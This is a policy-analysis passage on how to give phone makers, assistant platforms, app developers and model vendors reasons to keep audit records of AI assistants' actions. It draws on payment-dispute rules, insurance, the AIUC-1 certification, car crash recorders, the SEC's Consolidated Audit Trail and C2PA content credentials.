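Official bodies mostly agree that every company in the chain should contribute. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, concluded that companies must share responsibility for supplying information, but left how to divide it for later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, proposing that developers build the logging and screens where users can inspect what an agent did for them, and that the organisations deploying agents protect the logs. Neither document gives companies much reason to supply records, and the reasons differ for device makers, platforms, app developers and model vendors.

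| Supplier | What it gains from a record | What it risks | Levers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Customers' trust; proof that the phone did what the assistant asked | Appearing to spy on its customers | Trust, regulation |
| Assistant platform | Sales to businesses; proof of what it told the app | Evidence of its own mistakes; court demands for users' data | Business customers, liability |
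| App developer | Payment disputes it can win; a place in the store | Refunds; development costs | Store rules, free tools, payment-dispute rules |
| Model vendor | Proof that the model received bad input | Evidence that the model chose badly; leaks of customers' prompts | Contracts, insurance, certification |

### Device makers

Customers may object to a device that records them, as Microsoft found with Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that people can search for things they have seen. Soon after Microsoft announced it in May 2024, security researchers found that it protected the stored data poorly. Microsoft delayed the feature, strengthened the encryption, made it opt-in and released it in April 2025. The messaging app Signal then changed its Windows version to block Recall's screenshots by default.

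An audit log needs to record much less than a stream of screenshots, but buyers may not see the difference. Companies that want buyers' trust therefore have a reason to keep logs short and store them on the device, where the user can read and delete them. Apple and Google already offer privacy reports of this kind, though these are better suited to reassuring customers than to settling later complaints.

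Regulation could extend them. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, entitles people to the data their connected products generate, and it covers virtual assistants that interact with those products. Since September 2026, makers have also had to design new products to make this data available. But the right covers only data a company can readily obtain, so it doesn't oblige a phone's maker to log the calendar access at event 2.

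A minimum retention period for a few fields would be a modest addition. For example, whenever an assistant spent money or contacted someone, the phone could keep the time, the calling program and the trace identifier for 90 days. A regulator could cover nearly all smartphones by dealing with Apple and Google, which supply their operating systems.

### Assistant platforms

Business customers already get better records than home users. OpenAI, for example, provides compliance logs for its Enterprise plan. Customers in regulated industries have an especially strong reason to ask for such records. A US lender that refuses someone credit, for instance, must be able to give the specific main reasons. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that most agent frameworks produced logs good enough for debugging, but in a working deployment in regulated finance, none could by itself produce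 a record of each decision that met this requirement. A bank has to build the missing part or get its supplier to build it.

A customer's bargaining power may not last. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that customers who can't easily switch supplier monitor it less. A vendor can then satisfy the purchasing rules with ordinary paperwork while doing too little to reduce harm. The paper's remedies include independent audit rights, incident reporting and portability, which makes switching easier. For an assistant, portability could mean exporting the audit trail in a format that another platform can read. A bank that could move three years of approval records to another platform would be in a much stronger position to complain to its current vendor.

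People at home have no purchasing department to ask for these records. But OpenAI has already built software that provides them to businesses, so engineering is probably not the main obstacle to offering individuals something similar.

Liability would give platforms a reason to extend these records to everyone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive resembles the second rule in the two-firm example because a company that withholds evidence can face a presumption against it. But the Directive doesn't cover a lost deposit.

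Liability can also discourage companies from supplying records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. It recommends changing liability and court disclosure rules so that companies don't benefit from destroying or suppressing incident data. For assistants, one way to do this would be to specify in advance which fields companies must record. A platform could then refuse to write an embarrassing internal report, but it would still have to produce the record of the booking call.

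### App developers

Payment-dispute rules are the most promising way to get app developers to supply their records, because they already require the company that took the money to provide much of the proof. When a customer disputes a card payment, the bank can reverse it (a chargeback). The booking company then has a limited time to send evidence. If it has none, it loses the $40 and usually pays a fee. The user doesn't need a lawyer, and no court has to divide the blame among the four companies.

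Visa's rules show that a payment network can directly reward record-keeping. Since April 2023, a merchant has been able to defeat certain claims of online fraud by producing two undisputed payments made on the same card 120 to 365 days earlier. Details such as the customer's account, device, internet address or delivery address have to match the disputed payment, so a merchant that didn't store them can't use the rule.

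This rule could also settle a dispute wrongly when an assistant made the payment. The booking company might show that the restaurant deposit came through the user's usual account, but that wouldn't show that the user had approved it. Card networks could instead ask for proof of the approval itself, either a signed payment mandate or a record of the wording the user saw and when they tapped to approve it. A company that had neither would lose the dispute.

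Visa put further pressure on large merchants in 2025 with a programme that charges fees when a merchant's disputes and fraud reports exceed 2.2% of its payments. The threshold falls to 1.5% in several regions from April 2026. The programme generally doesn't apply to merchants with fewer than 1,500 such cases a month, so a small booking company would face only the individual chargebacks.

Payment rules don't cover the message to the wrong Sam, because it involved no payment. Store rules can cover both messages and charges. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's app directory to submissions in December 2025, it required developers to label whether each tool only reads data or changes something. Its review of submissions could also reject any tool that charges a card but has no approval field in its log. Like any store rule, this one wouldn't apply to a restaurant's public booking page.

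Free tools would lower the cost of complying. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard logging format for AI agents, which could save each developer from inventing one. The proposal was an individual's draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force had not endorsed, and the March version was due to expire on September 29. Platforms could spread such a format through their software kits, although Huynh and colleagues thought platforms might also have to change their architecture.

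### Model vendors

A platform could require record-keeping in its contract with the model vendor. It might ask the vendor to report the exact model version with every answer, keep a hash of each prompt for a year, and confirm on request whether a safety filter had acted. Large platforms can probably negotiate these terms. Small ones will find it harder, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the business market for model access, according to Trout and colleagues.

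Insurers may be able to ask for records on behalf of many customers at once. Until recently, most insurance for AI agents' mistakes was "silent", meaning that the policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, filed forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms.

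A company with one of these exclusions has to bear the loss itself or buy separate cover. Specialist insurers now sell policies for AI failures with limits of up to $50 million, and they need records to decide what to pay.

Insurers especially need to separate a model's mistakes from those of the software around it. Thousands of companies may rely on the same model, so one defect could lead to claims from all of them at once, and insurers may therefore want to exclude losses that begin with the model. To apply that exclusion, someone has to rerun the prompt without the surrounding software, check what data the system retrieved, and read the instructions the model received. Trout and colleagues consider the exclusion effectively unenforceable without logs. The same evidence would show whether the model at event 9 had received both Sams.

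They would also like model vendors to send insurers data about their policyholders, such as model versions, tool calls and how often humans approve actions. This could help a vendor's customers get cheaper insurance. It would also give the insurer a detailed picture of those customers' businesses, and perhaps of their users, so the vendor would need clear limits on what it shared. Even with good data, few claims would be large enough to justify a full investigation.

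Certification is cheaper than investigating each claim. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched a standard called AIUC-1. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compared it to SOC 2, the security certificate that start-ups use to reassure business customers, according to Fortune (2025). arc42's *AIUC-1* lists audit trails and logging of all an agent's actions among the standard's principles, and the Cloud Security Alliance explains that an independent audit checks the evidence. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (February 2026) reported a policy for the voice AI company ElevenLabs that covers data leaks and financial losses from invented answers.

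AIUC-1 puts little direct pressure on model vendors, because it certifies the agent that a company builds on a model and contains no controls for the vendor that supplies the model. A platform seeking the certificate might still choose a vendor that makes logging easier.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from a standard it writes and could attract more customers by making the standard easy to meet. Its main counter-argument is that losses on certified agents would cost it money too. The insurance report discloses that Trout and two other contributors work for AIUC. It compares AIUC-1 favourably with the international standard ISO 42001 because AIUC-1 sets performance benchmarks and changes every quarter, but acknowledges that this makes AIUC-1 more burdensome. There is little public evidence yet on whether certified companies keep records that would settle a dispute.

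Private standards can become important without starting as law. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment, and North American electrical codes later came to require certified products. That took decades, and AI assistants may be harder to certify because, unlike sprinklers, they can change their behaviour after a software update.

### Car event data recorders

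Carmakers installed similar recorders before any regulator asked for them. The computer that controls an airbag has to measure a crash anyway, so saving the measurements takes little extra effort. Carmakers could use them to improve their airbags and to answer drivers who blamed the car.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that about 64% of new light vehicles from the 2005 model year had some form of crash-data recorder. Its first rule, in 2006, left recorders optional but required any maker that fitted one to save 15 basic items, including the car's speed in the five seconds before a crash, and to ensure that a tool for reading the data was on sale. In 2012 NHTSA proposed making recorders compulsory, but it withdrew the proposal in 2019, by which time more than 99% of new light vehicles had a compliant recorder. The EU has required them in all new cars since July 2024.

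This suggests that regulators can start by standardising the records that companies already keep. An equivalent rule for assistants might require any platform that offers an activity history to include approvals in it and let the user export it. Privacy rules can develop at the same time, as they did for cars. In 2015, Congress made the data in a car's recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee.

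But a car recorder saves its data when a crash abruptly changes the car's speed, whereas an unapproved deposit looks like any other payment until someone complains, perhaps six weeks later. Like a flight recorder, a car recorder has everything it measures on board. And because crashes can kill people, insurers and lawyers have good reason to pay someone to read the data.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

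The closest precedent for joining many companies' records is the Consolidated Audit Trail, which follows orders for shares and options across US markets. Regulators used to combine data from separate systems, which sometimes had no common fields for matching records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered a single trail in 2012 and approved the plan in 2016. In July 2024, the exchanges told the SEC that the trail was fully in place.

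It works on a huge scale, but it has cost far more than expected. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives these figures:

| | Expected in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | Over $248 million in the first 2025 budget; about $156 million for 2026 |
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |

Building the consolidated audit trail cost more than $500 million on top of those costs, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. But at the 2025 budget and 2024 volume, each million events cost about $1.60, so collecting the restaurant request's ten events would cost less than two thousandths of a cent. The cost per event was clearly not the main problem, although prompts are much longer than trading records and the $1.60 figure leaves out each firm's own reporting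 costs.

The industry fought over who should pay for the audit trail. In 2023 the SEC let exchanges pass their entire share of the costs on to brokers, although the original plan had expected both groups to contribute. A brokers' trade group and Citadel Securities challenged the decision. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with them, partly because the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis, according to InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire*.

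That left the trail without an approved source of income. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) recognised no revenue for the year and projected that the operator's $119 million reserve would become a $37 million shortfall. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) set out a new funding model in March, and the same two opponents went back to court. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supported them. Later in March, the SEC reduced the system's data retention period and processing to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

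On November 20, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and ask Congress to fund it. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports the argument that the current structure gave the participants poor incentives to control spending. SIFMA, a trade body whose members include brokers, had complained of "insular decision making" in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the proposal would also require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. The booking company's clock in the earlier example was about 90 seconds slow, which is about 1,800 times that limit. The SEC is accepting comments until January 25, 2027.

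Privacy objections also changed the trail. The SEC first let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, then most names and addresses, and made the removal of personal data permanent in January 2026. Investigators now have to use other systems to find out who was behind an order. An assistant's trail would face stronger objections because it could include people's messages and medical appointments.

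The SEC could order 29 exchanges and associations to build the stock market audit trail, and those bodies had power over their member brokers. No regulator has that kind of authority over a phone maker, a model vendor and a restaurant booking site together. The stock market trail also serves regulators, and an ordinary investor can't use it to dispute a trade. An audit trail for assistants can avoid some of the expense if the four companies keep their own records and join them only after a complaint. However, Reid and colleagues warn that companies sharing an environment under agreed rules may still have conflicting incentives, and the funding dispute is an example.

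### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for recording how an image or video was made and edited. A camera or AI model attaches a signed record, called content credentials, to the file. Leica released the first camera with content credentials built in, the M11-P, in October 2023. OpenAI began adding them to images from its DALL-E 3 model in early 2024, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have added them to photos from their camera app since 2025.

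Many of these records disappear when people share the file. Social media platforms routinely compress uploads and remove metadata, partly because a photo's metadata can reveal where someone lives. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

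Companies that create the records can promote them as a feature, but platforms gain little from preserving them. The booking app also gains little from receiving a trace identifier, which mostly helps others investigate the app's charges. Voluntary adoption by device makers and model vendors therefore wouldn't be enough. California passed a law in 2025 to address this problem for content credentials. From January 2027, it is due to bar large platforms from knowingly removing such data where they can feasibly keep it.

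A lost trace identifier does less damage than a lost credential, because each company's full record stays on its own servers and an investigator may still be able to match the entries. The user with an unwanted deposit can also ask for the money back, whereas someone who sees an unlabelled video usually has nothing to claim, so the platform has less reason to care.

### Would these duties favour large companies?

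A duty to keep records costs a small company more per customer than a large one. Suppose adding approval logging to a booking app takes a developer a week and costs $3,000. That is $3 per booking if the app handles 1,000 bookings in the first year, and 0.03 cents if it handles 10 million.

Europe's experience with GDPR supports this worry. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that the law led about a third of the apps on Google's store to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have been careless with people's data, but probably not all. Large platforms could also use record-keeping rules as an excuse to keep competitors out of their stores.

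These are good reasons to keep the duty short but weaker reasons to have none, because missing records can hurt small developers too. A booking company with no log has to accept the platform's version of events and will lose chargebacks it deserved to win.

Exempting every small company would leave out many of the apps that charge cards, and therefore many records of events like event 7. Basing the duty on what the app does would be better. A tool that only looks up opening hours wouldn't have to keep anything, while one that takes deposits would have to use code supplied by the platform to record the amount, the time, the trace identifier and the wording the user approved. The platform should have to follow the same rules for its own apps and let rejected developers appeal. It should also have to supply the code free of charge, because otherwise it could pass the whole cost on to developers,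 as the exchanges were allowed to do with their brokers.
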